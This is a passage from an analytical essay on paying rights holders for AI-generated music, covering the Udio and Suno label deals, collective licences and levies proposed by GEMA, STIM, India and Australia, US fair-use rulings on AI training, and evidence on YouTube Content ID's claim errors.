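Universal Music Group settled its copyright suit against Udio on 29 October 2025. Udio paid compensation and took licences for recordings and for publishing rights, which cover the underlying songs. The companies planned to launch a subscription service in 2026 with models trained on licensed music (Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*). Artists can choose whether to take part. Those who do will earn money both when Udio trains on their music and when an output is obviously based on it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, an opinion piece by Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for licensed training.

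For owners who join, payment for training also covers the memorised copies to which the Munich court objected.

Sanchez's *A New Era of Music* announced that Udio's new service would let users sing in an artist's voice, remix songs into another genre and combine several songs, within permissions that the artists set. It also said that downloads would end that day. Udio offered subscribers extra credits and, after complaints, gave users 48 hours to retrieve their songs, as LexisNexis' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads* reported.

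Udio has since signed Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin, the publisher Kobalt and the distributor Believe. Sony has not signed, and it sued Udio a second time in July 2026 (Moon (2026), in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). In September, Kyncl still described Udio's licensed service as upcoming.

Suno has moved faster. It settled with Warner in November 2025 and promised to release licensed models in 2026. On 9 September 2026 it released the v6 models and began retiring the old ones. Brody said Suno had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data. According to the company, the user data are records of which of two versions a user preferred, not audio that users uploaded. Suno developed the models with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe.

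Suno still refuses prompts that ask directly for a known artist or song. It says it will later offer opt-in products that pay participating artists. So its main service combines a payment to labels with the kind of prompt filter that supporters of blocking want.

Other companies are building on the opt-in idea. In September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced that it had licensed ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, to develop a separate platform for remixes and mashups of participating artists' songs. Spotify plans to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027 and is considering charging $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

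Remix services avoid much of the difficulty of matching. If a user picks "Daddy Cool" from a menu and asks for a country version, the menu choice identifies the song, so the service doesn't need software to recognise it in the result. These products may show whether people will pay for licensed copies and whether artists will agree to them, but they will show much less about whether a service can detect copies that users didn't ask for.

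### What the companies have disclosed about the money

The companies have outlined these deals but withheld the amounts. Universal and Udio did not disclose their financial terms, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit*. Brody confirmed that Suno shares revenue with rights holders but declined to give the terms. Without these terms, outsiders cannot tell what share of revenue rights holders receive, how Udio divides its payments between training and outputs, or how much a label keeps before paying its artists.

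It is also unclear when artists will be paid. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that labels would earn money from launch day, but artists only once the later products exist. Kyncl told his staff that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. Both could be right if Warner collects its share now and passes part of it on under its contracts with artists, but the companies have not explained the timing.

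Complete Music Update (2025) quoted Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition, a lobby group, as saying that "participation without fair compensation isn't partnership; it's just permission". Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, has told staff that the company will ask artists before an AI imitates their voices, and songwriters before an AI reworks their songs. Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio* reports that the major labels have resisted calls for explicit consent in their other licensing.

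The published terms also don't specify whether matching affects anyone's pay. Newton-Rex's description of payment for outputs comes closest to the Content ID model. But Universal listed fingerprinting alongside filtering as a control on Udio's service, and the share Suno announced is of subscription revenue. On the public record, no large generator has yet shown that it pays the owner of a matched song because of the match.

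### Payment with restrictions added

The Udio deal added both payment and restriction, so it is a poor example of payment replacing restriction. Udio became a walled garden, a service whose outputs people can use inside it but cannot download or distribute elsewhere. In July 2026 it added digital rights management, technology that controls how people can play and copy a file, to its streams (Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026)). Sanchez told his interviewer that most rights holders and artists need a "highly controlled ecosystem" before they are comfortable with the technology.

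Suno is more open, but Warner obtained limits there too. Only paying subscribers can download songs, and their downloads are capped each month. SiliconANGLE (2025) interpreted this change as an attempt to reduce the number of generated songs on streaming platforms. Universal has licensed Udio and ElevenLabs but is still suing Suno. It may be holding out for a better price, or it may object to downloads at any price. Public information doesn't show which.

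Generated songs that copy nobody's work pass every fingerprint check but can still take a share of streaming royalties. Matching cannot address this competition, but download limits can, and Udio responds to it by keeping such songs off other platforms altogether. Copyright owners who want to be paid for these songs need a payment scheme that does not depend on finding a match.

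## The case for pooled licences and levies

Someone who generates quiet guitar music for a cooking video benefits from the work of thousands of guitarists, but matching software will not identify any of them to pay. Supporters of pooled payment would instead charge the generator's operator a share of its revenue, put the money in a fund and divide it among rights holders by a published formula, even though nobody can say whose work shaped which output.

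In the earlier example, rights holders received 3 cents of a subscriber's $10 when the service paid only for matched songs. With 30 percent of the whole subscription, they would receive $3, and the service would not have to settle disputes over a cent and a half.

Paris and Benghozi (2025), in *Generative AI, online platforms and compensation for content*, explain why tracing is the wrong basis for payment in most cases. Copyright traditionally pays for a work in proportion to the revenue it brings in, but a single work's contribution to a generated output is often too complex to quantify. They call for a new framework without saying what it should be. Pooled payment has long been used to deal with much the same problem.

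Pools also pay something to people with no bargaining power, such as an illustrator who could never get OpenAI to negotiate. A licence for the whole catalogue can also include permission to train AI models on it.

### How collective payment works

In one evening, a bar may play a hundred recorded songs by writers its owner has never heard of. A collecting society sells the bar a blanket licence, which covers public performance of every song in its repertoire for one fee. The fee depends on something easy to check, such as the size of the room or, for a radio station, its revenue. Societies in different countries license each other's repertoires, so a bar in Munich can play a Swedish song without contacting anyone in Sweden.

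Dividing the money is a separate task. Radio stations report what they played, and for bars the society estimates use from samples or radio play. It deducts its costs and pays members according to the estimated use of their songs. Rough estimates don't affect what a bar owes.

In the United States, the two largest societies, ASCAP and BMI, operate under antitrust settlements that date from 1941, and a federal judge sets the fee if a society and a user cannot agree. So even in a system that songwriters join voluntarily, a court sets some of the prices.

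A private-copying levy requires no licence. When Germans began taping music at home, GEMA wanted sellers to report the name of everyone who bought a tape recorder. Germany's highest civil court refused in 1964, and the next year parliament instead put a charge on the recorders, which buyers paid regardless of what they recorded.

The US Congress passed a similar law, the Audio Home Recording Act, in 1992. The Act charged 2% of the wholesale price of a digital audio recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, and 3% on blank media. The money went to artists, publishers and related parties. *Consent and Compensation*, by the law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024), treats the Act as a precedent for AI.

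Extended collective licensing falls between a blanket licence and a levy. The Nordic countries introduced it for broadcasting in the early 1960s. A society that already represents a substantial share of songwriters, for example, negotiates a licence in the ordinary way, and the law then extends that licence to songwriters who never joined. They can claim the same payment as members and can usually withdraw their songs. The price still comes from bargaining, but the law treats owners who don't object as having consented, as OpenAI's first policy for characters in Sora did, except that here the society owes them money.

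### From file sharing to generators

The idea of a general levy for online copying comes from the fight over file sharing. Neil Netanel's *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free Peer-to-Peer File Sharing* (2003) proposed a charge on products and services that gained value from file sharing, such as internet access and music players. In return, people could freely copy and adapt works for non-commercial purposes. William Fisher's *Promises to Keep* (2004) described a similar system in more detail. Owners would register their recordings and films with a government office, which would tax the relevant devices and services, estimate how often people used each work, and pay owners accordingly.

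No country adopted either plan. French deputies voted for something close to it in December 2005 and reversed themselves the following March.

Netanel's and Fisher's plans both relied on counting how often each work was used. A downloaded copy of "Daddy Cool" is still recognisable as that song, so an official can count the downloads and send Boney M.'s publisher its share. Nobody can count uses that way when an AI output blends works together. A version of either plan for AI generators can keep the charge but needs another way to divide the money.

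### Licences that collecting societies offer

In September 2024, GEMA became the first collecting society to introduce a licensing model for generative AI. Under GEMA's *Two components*, the company that provides the generator pays 30% of its net income from the service. GEMA's examples of net income are subscription fees and other revenue from outputs, so it appears to mean revenue, not profit. If it meant profit, a loss-making company would owe only the minimum royalty, which depends on how much output the service produces.

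A second payment covers later use of the generated music. If the maker of the cooking video earns money from the generated guitar track, rights holders receive a share, which must be at least what they would get for music written by people. The licence applies to every generative service in the German market, wherever the company trained its model.

GEMA's 30% rate is ambitious. Streaming services pay about 15% of their revenue to songwriters and publishers, whom GEMA represents. The owners of the recordings would want their own payment in addition to GEMA's share. GEMA also sells a separate licence for tools that analyse or transcribe music but don't generate it. GEMA's *FAQ on the AI lawsuit* describes a licence fee as the aim of its cases against OpenAI and Suno.

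EU law lets rightholders withdraw all their rights, or just one category of them, from a collecting society on no more than six months' notice. But withdrawing a song from GEMA does not remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

STIM, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, launched a smaller licence in September 2025. Music Business Worldwide reported that it began with two start-ups and a "deliberately limited repertoire". The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Simon Gozzi of STIM told Euronews (2025) that AI companies would pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, with an upfront payment when they train on a work.

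STIM's AI music licence covers only works whose creators explicitly agreed, according to RouteNote's *Collecting society, STIM launches pioneering AI music licence for creators*. STIM's *License for AI services* requires a new licence whenever a company retrains its model, so owners can bargain again over each version. Licensees must also ensure that generated music does not erode the royalties that pay for conventional music, which will be hard for a start-up to do once its songs reach Spotify.

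STIM's collective licence still requires tracing. Licensees must hire an approved company to estimate which recordings influenced each output and by how much. This way of dividing revenue is untested.

### Statutory proposals

India's government has proposed the most compulsory version. In December 2025 a committee working for its industry department recommended a mandatory blanket licence, as LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reported. Developers would have the right to train on any lawfully accessed work and would pay royalties set under statute. These would be based on revenue and due only once a developer launched a commercial product. One non-profit body, CRCAT, would collect them for members and non-members. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that publishers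 would have no opt-out. The committee had considered voluntary and extended collective licensing and found both unsuitable, according to AI Spectrum India.

The plan has stalled. The committee's second paper was due by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it had not been prepared.

Australia's government is considering something closer to the Nordic model. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes confidential consultation papers that a senator tabled in September 2026. Under one option, AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and other rights organisations, and those deals would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under the other, a company that had signed enough deals could train on any unprotected Australian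 material. Either way, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

AI companies themselves pitched a fund for creatives that summer, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026). By early November, the government had released no draft law, and a parliamentary committee has since found that creators must keep control of their work.

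In the EU, the detailed proposals have come from scholars. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia want a statutory right to payment for authors whose works train a model, with rates left to negotiation. Martin Senftleben prefers a lump-sum levy on what generators produce, because the outputs are what compete with human work. His levy would cover the cooking-video guitar track even if the model had trained only on licensed music. Under both proposals, AI providers would pay and authors would have no veto. EU bodies have been considering a statutory licence, according to Chaimanowong's *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), but none is law.

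Pasquale and Sun's scheme combines a levy with a limited right to opt out. A central authority would charge AI providers and pay the owners whose work they had used without a licence. The levy could be a share of revenue. At 5%, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would owe $500 million. It could also be based on spending. Legislators might decide that AI companies should pay as much for training data as they spend on engineers or on computing equipment, since they need all three. Companies that license part of their data would get a discount, and small or non-profit providers might pay nothing.

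Owners could opt out of this scheme only after documenting that the model had produced something that infringed their copyright. A guitarist whose playing appears only in blended outputs has no infringement to document. Opting out is therefore hardest for the people who most need a pool because nobody will ever match an output to them.

According to a summary by the Indian technology association Nasscom, which Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quote in a letter to Australia's prime minister, the US Copyright Office found a developing market in training licences and recommended letting it mature before the government intervened. However, the Office, which advises Congress, suggested in its May 2025 report that extended collective licensing be considered if the market failed for a particular type of work.

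### Dividing $36 million

A music generator with one million subscribers paying $10 a month would take in $120 million a year. At GEMA's 30% rate, the pool would be $36 million. If the pool covered 100 million works, about the number of tracks on a large streaming service, and divided the money equally, each work would earn 36 cents a year.

A collecting society could divide the pool by streaming share instead. If people stream those works 5 trillion times a year, roughly the worldwide total, every million streams earns $7.20 from the pool. A work with the average 50,000 streams still gets 36 cents, but most works have far fewer streams and would get less.

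| | Equal split | By streaming share | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter with 50 songs, 10,000 streams each | $18 | $3.60 | $10.80 |
| Star with 200 songs, 10 billion streams in total | $72 | $72,000 | $36,036 |

The star's $72,000 from the pool is large only in comparison with the songwriter's $3.60. At 0.3 to 0.5 cents a stream, the same 10 billion streams already earn rights holders $30 million to $50 million, so the pool adds about 0.2%.

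Pasquale and Sun anticipate the complaint that payments would be trivial. They take a dataset of nearly 200,000 e-books and imagine a single levy of $5 million on OpenAI, which gives at least $25 a book. A $50 million levy on Microsoft would give $250 a book, and the charge could recur every year and cover many companies. Their figures are higher than 36 cents mainly because they divide by 200,000 rather than 100 million.

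Pools could also grow. In *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, projects that generated music could bring in nearly $17 billion a year by 2028. Thirty percent of that would be about $51 for each of the 100 million works. CISAC's members would collect the money, so its projection deserves some caution.

An equal split makes small payments, but its more serious flaw is that it rewards people for registering large numbers of generated songs. At the earlier price of 5 cents a song, someone could generate a million songs for $50,000, register them and collect about $356,000 in the first year. The stock-image company Shutterstock shares its AI licensing revenue in proportion to the volume each contributor supplied, and Chaimanowong warns that schemes of this kind may encourage people to submit large amounts of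 generated material. The pool could exclude generated works, but then it would need a reliable way to recognise them. Dividing the money in proportion to streams is harder to exploit because songs that nobody plays earn nothing, although fraudsters already pay for fake plays.

A society could also divide the pool using the generator's prompt logs. If a tenth of prompts ask for disco, it could send a tenth of the pool to disco recordings, shared in proportion to their streams. This would reflect what users want more closely than either simple formula, and the society would not need to determine which recordings shaped a song. The method would not work for prompts that name no genre, such as "something upbeat".

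### Objections to the pool

Administration costs are the easiest objection to quantify. According to *Significantly higher royalties for music creators*, GEMA is cutting its commission on streaming and downloads from 10% to 9% in 2026 and 7% in 2027, which will add more than €6 million a year to payouts. At a 7% commission, running the example pool would cost $2.5 million and reduce the equal payment to 33 cents.

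A new pool would probably cost more. GEMA's saving of €6 million from three percentage points implies that it handles around €200 million of online income, several times the size of the example pool. It also already has its members' bank details. Finding non-members is harder. When a new American collecting body took over streaming royalties for songwriters in 2021, the services handed it about $424 million that they had not matched to anyone. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) raises the same worry about India's plan, citing a labour welfare fund of 52 billion rupees as an example of money collected but not paid out.

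Another complaint is that the money will go to people who are already famous. The table supports this for streaming share. The problem may get worse when the parties negotiate the formula, because the three major labels have done well in earlier negotiations. Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* reports that they obtained advance payments, favourable licences and up to 18% of Spotify's shares between them.

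Supporters can reply that a published formula can at least be disputed, unlike the terms of Suno's and Udio's private deals, and that a society could split part of the pool equally. Pasquale and Sun go further, arguing that a levy would be justified even if nobody found a fair way to share it out, because companies should not keep gains from work they took without consent. That argument supports charging AI companies, but it gives a struggling songwriter little reason to support the scheme.

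Small countries may also be unable to reserve a pool's money for their own creators. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund reserved for Australians would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment of American rights holders. If so, much of the money in an Australian pool divided according to streams would go to American catalogues.

Owners worry more about rates set by politics, because a statutory rate also tends to cap private ones. If any developer can get the whole catalogue for 5% of revenue, none will sign a private deal at 8%. In a letter to the Australian prime minister that many other owners' groups signed, News/Media Alliance (2026) said Australia's proposals would destroy fast-developing voluntary markets.

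Pasquale and Sun reply that the US government already sets prices for many uses of music, and that legislators can work towards a reasonable figure as each side challenges the other's estimates. Such pricing has a mixed record. The 1992 levy dated quickly, because an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the law did not cover a portable MP3 player. A charge set as a percentage of revenue should last longer. It works well for Suno, which sells only music, but badly for a general chatbot that writes lyrics among many other tasks. Paris and Benghozi describe the same difficulty with Google, where nobody can separate what news contributes from what everything else the company indexes contributes.

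Copyright owners object most strongly to losing the power to refuse. The Digital Creators Coalition says the Australian options would reduce copyright to "a mere entitlement to some form of untested fund". Opt-outs lessen this loss, but they burden small owners most, as Sora's form did.

A scheme could let owners leave easily and still work. Pasquale and Sun point out that few people use opt-outs, and cite researchers who matched the quality of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with about 3% of the data. If results like that carry over to music, a developer could lose many catalogues without losing much quality. India's refusal to let owners leave would then look hard to defend.

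What owners give up in a pool depends on the rights they have without it. The guitarist already has no legal way to refuse the cooking-video track, so a pool covering outputs takes nothing from him and adds a little income. A compulsory licence would remove any power he has to keep his recordings out of training, and courts are still deciding whether he has it. If he does, he would lose it in exchange for payment at a rate he did not set. If he does not, AI companies owe him nothing for blended outputs, and only a legislature can make them pay.

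## The case for filtering near-copies and paying for nothing else

AI developers, some civil-liberties groups and some copyright scholars think legislatures should leave the law as it is. They argue that a recording's owner controls near-copies of it, but not what a person or program learns from it. A service should therefore block or license near-copies and owe nothing for the rest of its output.

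Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* gives a developer's version of this case. Google considers training on the open web to be fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying. It recommends output filters against material too similar to existing works, and lets websites opt out of training. Groups that don't sell AI models have also defended training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil-liberties group, has argued in court alongside library associations that training without a licence can be lawful.

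### Why leave blended outputs free

A guitarist owes no royalties to the players he learned from, and supporters of filtering only near-copies see no reason to charge when a generator makes the same kind of music. A levy would charge for chord progressions and picking patterns that copyright doesn't protect, and the money would go to people who could not have sued over the track.

They also argue that payment favours rich companies. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote in 2024 that only the richest AI companies could pay for the most valuable material in advance, which would protect them from competition by smaller developers and open-source models. He quoted a lawyer for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had said that the data needed was "so massive that even collective licensing really can't work".

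The argument about small firms holds only for some kinds of payment. A $10 million advance would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. A 5% share of revenue would take the same proportion from both, so it wouldn't favor the large company in this way. Minimum fees bring the problem back, because a free service with no revenue might still owe GEMA's minimum royalty. O'Reilly himself wanted companies to pay for outputs instead of training, and cited Content ID as a precedent.

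The lawyer's claim now looks weak, at least for music, because Suno has switched to licensed recordings. But a student with a good idea for a music model probably could not afford deals like the ones Suno signed with Warner and BMG.

### A narrow filter for computer code

GitHub Copilot, a code assistant made by a Microsoft subsidiary, has offered a filter of this kind since 2022. Copilot suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Its training data included a lot of public code under open-source licences, which let anyone reuse the code on certain conditions, such as crediting the author. Copilot sometimes suggests code that matches an existing project, and users can choose how it handles those matches.

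If a programmer chooses to block matches, GitHub's software compares each suggestion and some of the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with the public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. If the programmer allows matches, the suggestion appears as usual. After accepting it, the programmer can open a list of the public projects that contain the same code, with the licence for each, and decide whether to credit the author or write something else.

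GitHub has estimated that about 1% of suggestions match public code at that length. Filtering those suggestions restricts users far less than Suno's refusal of any prompt that names an artist. Nobody gets paid under this approach, but that matters less for code than for music because many open-source programmers ask only for credit.

The minimum match length is a compromise. At 150 characters, a filter mostly ignores short routines that many programmers write the same way. But the 15 words of lyrics that the Munich court protected are well under 150 characters, so a lyrics filter with GitHub's threshold would let them through. A much shorter threshold would start to catch ordinary phrases.

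### Bartz v Anthropic

The legal part of the argument depends on fair use. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify. Developers rely heavily on the Google Books case, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Generative Slate* (2025) predicted. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of whole books because the public could only search them and read short snippets, which could not replace the books.

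In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in California became the first judge to apply fair use to a generative model. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for training on their books. Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors also complained that Claude would help people write competing books, which Alsup compared to objecting to schools teaching children to write well.

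Anthropic's software for stopping infringing text before it reached users counted in the company's favour. The authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone a copy of their books, and Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if infringing text had reached users. He also assumed, as they contended, that the model held compressed copies of their books, and still found the training fair. The Munich judges reached the opposite conclusion about memorised lyrics, so an output filter could be enough for Alsup but not for them.

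His ruling allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them in a central library. Facing a class action over those copies, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) says the settlement was approved in July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

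That description is misleading, because Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair, and the money settled claims over piracy. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought those 480,000 books for less than $10 million. On the narrow view, a developer should pay for its copy, as any reader does, and owe no royalty for learning from it. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning about training.

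### Kadrey v Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. He agreed that the use was transformative. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but their expert had extracted only short fragments. They also argued that Meta's copying deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected that as circular, because an owner could claim lost fees for any unpaid use.

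That part of the ruling helps the narrow view a good deal. But Chhabria also described a theory of harm, market dilution, that he thought could defeat fair use in many other cases and that doesn't require near-copies. A developer copies books to build a model, and people then use it to produce so many cheap books of the same kind that the originals sell fewer copies. Chhabria thought generated novels would do little to Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to go on writing.

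He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, reasoning that a model can "generate countless competing works" with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *AI and the Fair Use Defense*).

Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs had barely raised dilution and had offered no meaningful evidence for it, which Chhabria wrote left him "no choice". His ruling covers only the thirteen plaintiffs, as the Indian law firm Fox Mandal points out, and his remarks on dilution don't bind other judges. But future plaintiffs can learn from those remarks what they need to prove, and Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* calls them a roadmap. The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view of dilution in its report the month before.

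### The rulings of 2026

The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer, in a case where the outputs contained nothing to filter. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine that took lawyers' questions and returned passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with passages from opinions. The contractor drafted many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw.

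On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, but the court considered training only an intermediate step and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), ROSS could have drawn its questions from ten million free opinions, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

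ROSS lost to Thomson Reuters even though its outputs took nothing from the company. This is a serious problem for the claim that only a near-copy takes something from an owner.

The ruling may not reach far, though. The judges stressed that ROSS's software was not generative and called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted before the appeal was argued that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with the authors suing them. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging, which goes well beyond the court's summary of its holding. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* reports that the same court had found in April that a for-profit company would probably win with a fair-use defence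 over building codes that had become law.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. The group represents authors who want their work to be widely available to read and reuse, so writers are on both sides of this dispute.

Two larger cases are still open. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked him in September to decide without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works without reproducing them, while the publishers say the copying creates products that compete with theirs.

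In California, music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs. Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). A Munich court rejected a similar argument OpenAI made about its users.

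At a hearing in October, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence of training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too. But Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. Her difficulty matters for the narrow rule because someone would have to sort outputs into near-copies and everything else. A verse that takes one line from each of eight songs, for example, doesn't fit clearly into either group.

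### Harm without a copy

Owners reply that even a perfect filter would not prevent their main injury, which is competition from outputs that copy nobody. The legal difficulty is connecting the guitarist's lost income to the copying of his work. A music model trained on ten million recordings would be almost exactly as good without his, so removing them would not bring back his listeners. If judges consider one owner at a time, nobody's recordings cause any dilution. But courts deciding fair use also consider what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, and a model trained without anybody's recordings would not compete with the owners. Judges who consider all the recordings together will find dilution much easier to prove.

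Even then, dilution is a better reason to require licences than to expect them to help. Suno's licensed models can fill a playlist as fast as its old ones did. Requiring permission would protect the guitarist from this competition only if most owners refused, and Warner and BMG have already agreed. Otherwise, he would get whatever money his label passes on.

The other reply is that the models owe their value to the works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American group of copyright owners and their organisations, told Stein that robust licensing markets for training already exist, and cited deals such as the one between The New York Times and Amazon. Chhabria similarly argued that if the companies need the books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

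Supporters of the narrow rule answer that copyright has never entitled owners to a share of all the value others draw from their work. A novelist owes nothing to the writers who taught her how plots work, even if she becomes rich. I think this describes the law on outputs correctly, but it does not settle whether the law should stay the same when one company can learn from every novelist at once and sell the result to millions of people. The comparison is also weaker if the company, unlike the novelist, did not buy or borrow the books it learned from.

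## What YouTube's Content ID shows about automatic claims

People who want generators to pay for near-copies can point to YouTube's Content ID, which already makes billions of automatic claims a year. The statistics YouTube has published since 2021 show how much the system does, but they are weak evidence of how often it claims the wrong video or pays the wrong company. An audit by outside researchers, a criminal case and studies of how creators behave are better evidence of those errors.

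### The figures for 2025

Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube had given 7,626 rights holders access to the system, and the 4,454 who used it accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, including removal requests. They averaged about 560,000 claims each, or some 1,500 a day, so in nearly every case nobody looked at the video first. Rights holders' staff made only 0.31% of the 2024 claims by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

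Content ID's users are mostly film studios, record labels, collecting societies and firms that manage rights for others. Everyone else has weaker tools. In 2025 about 296,000 people and companies requested removals through a public web form, and about 173,000 used a tool that finds copies of their own videos on other channels.

Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90% of the 2025 claims. By December 2024 Content ID had earned them a total of more than $12 billion in advertising revenue. The total two years earlier was more than $9 billion, according to YouTube, so they received roughly $3 billion in 2023 and 2024. The system made about 4.2 billion claims in those years, or around 70 cents a claim. That average is rough, since older claims go on earning and a few popular videos probably bring in much of the money. Even so, it is more than forty times the 1.5 cents that a matched song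 earned in the earlier generator example.

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. An uploader counts as winning if the company that made the claim releases it or doesn't answer within 30 days. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. 10,698 claims reached the stage at which a rights holder must sue or let the video stay up. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so courts could have ruled on about a hundred claims at most.

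### Why few disputes do not mean few mistakes

YouTube's first report, which covered the first half of 2021, showed similar proportions, and commentators interpreted it differently. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) took the 0.5% dispute rate as a sign that few Content ID claims were unjustified. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* concluded from the same numbers that overblocking does occur.

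In 2025, rights holders dropped about 8.7 million claims after a dispute, or one in every 290 claims. If every dropped claim was wrong, and everyone who received a wrong claim disputed it, the error rate would be about 0.35%. If only one person in ten disputed a wrong claim, it would be 3.5%, and if one in fifty did, it would be 17%. These rough estimates depend almost entirely on how many people dispute wrong claims, which the statistics don't measure. Some dropped claims were probably valid but not worth defending, which would lower all three numbers.

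Many uploaders have good reasons not to dispute a claim. Someone whose holiday video earns nothing loses no money when a label runs advertisements on it. The claimant also decides both the first dispute and the appeal, which one creator compared to a murderer deciding his own verdict. Other uploaders cut out the claimed passage, and YouTube counts the claims against them as unchallenged.

YouTube published a breakdown for the second half of 2023 that follows the claims through each stage:

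| Stage, July to December 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the claimant rejected | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals against those rejections | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 |
| Failed appeals that ended with removal of the video | 13,486 |
| Formal legal objections to those removals | 2,996 |

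Ninety-four percent of uploaders whose disputes failed did not appeal. More than half of appeals succeeded, so some of the 1.3 million people who did not appeal would probably have won, although those who appealed may have had stronger cases.

Giving up instead of appealing can be sensible. A company that rejects an appeal has to request the video's removal, which brings a strike, and an uploader who gets three strikes within 90 days loses the channel. In the 2023 figures, 13,486 removals followed 179,008 appeals, or about one for every thirteen. Someone who lives on a channel's income might reasonably decline that risk when only a few dollars of advertising revenue are at stake. EFF, the civil-liberties group that has defended AI training in court, argues in its white paper on Content ID that fear of losing the account gives the system much of its power.

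Even lawyers have hesitated to contest Content ID claims. New York University's law school posted a video of a panel on musical similarity, and Content ID flagged it because experts from both sides of the "Blurred Lines" case had played parts of the songs. The school was sure the video was lawful but could not work out whether losing a dispute would delete its channel, so it held back. The claims later disappeared without explanation.

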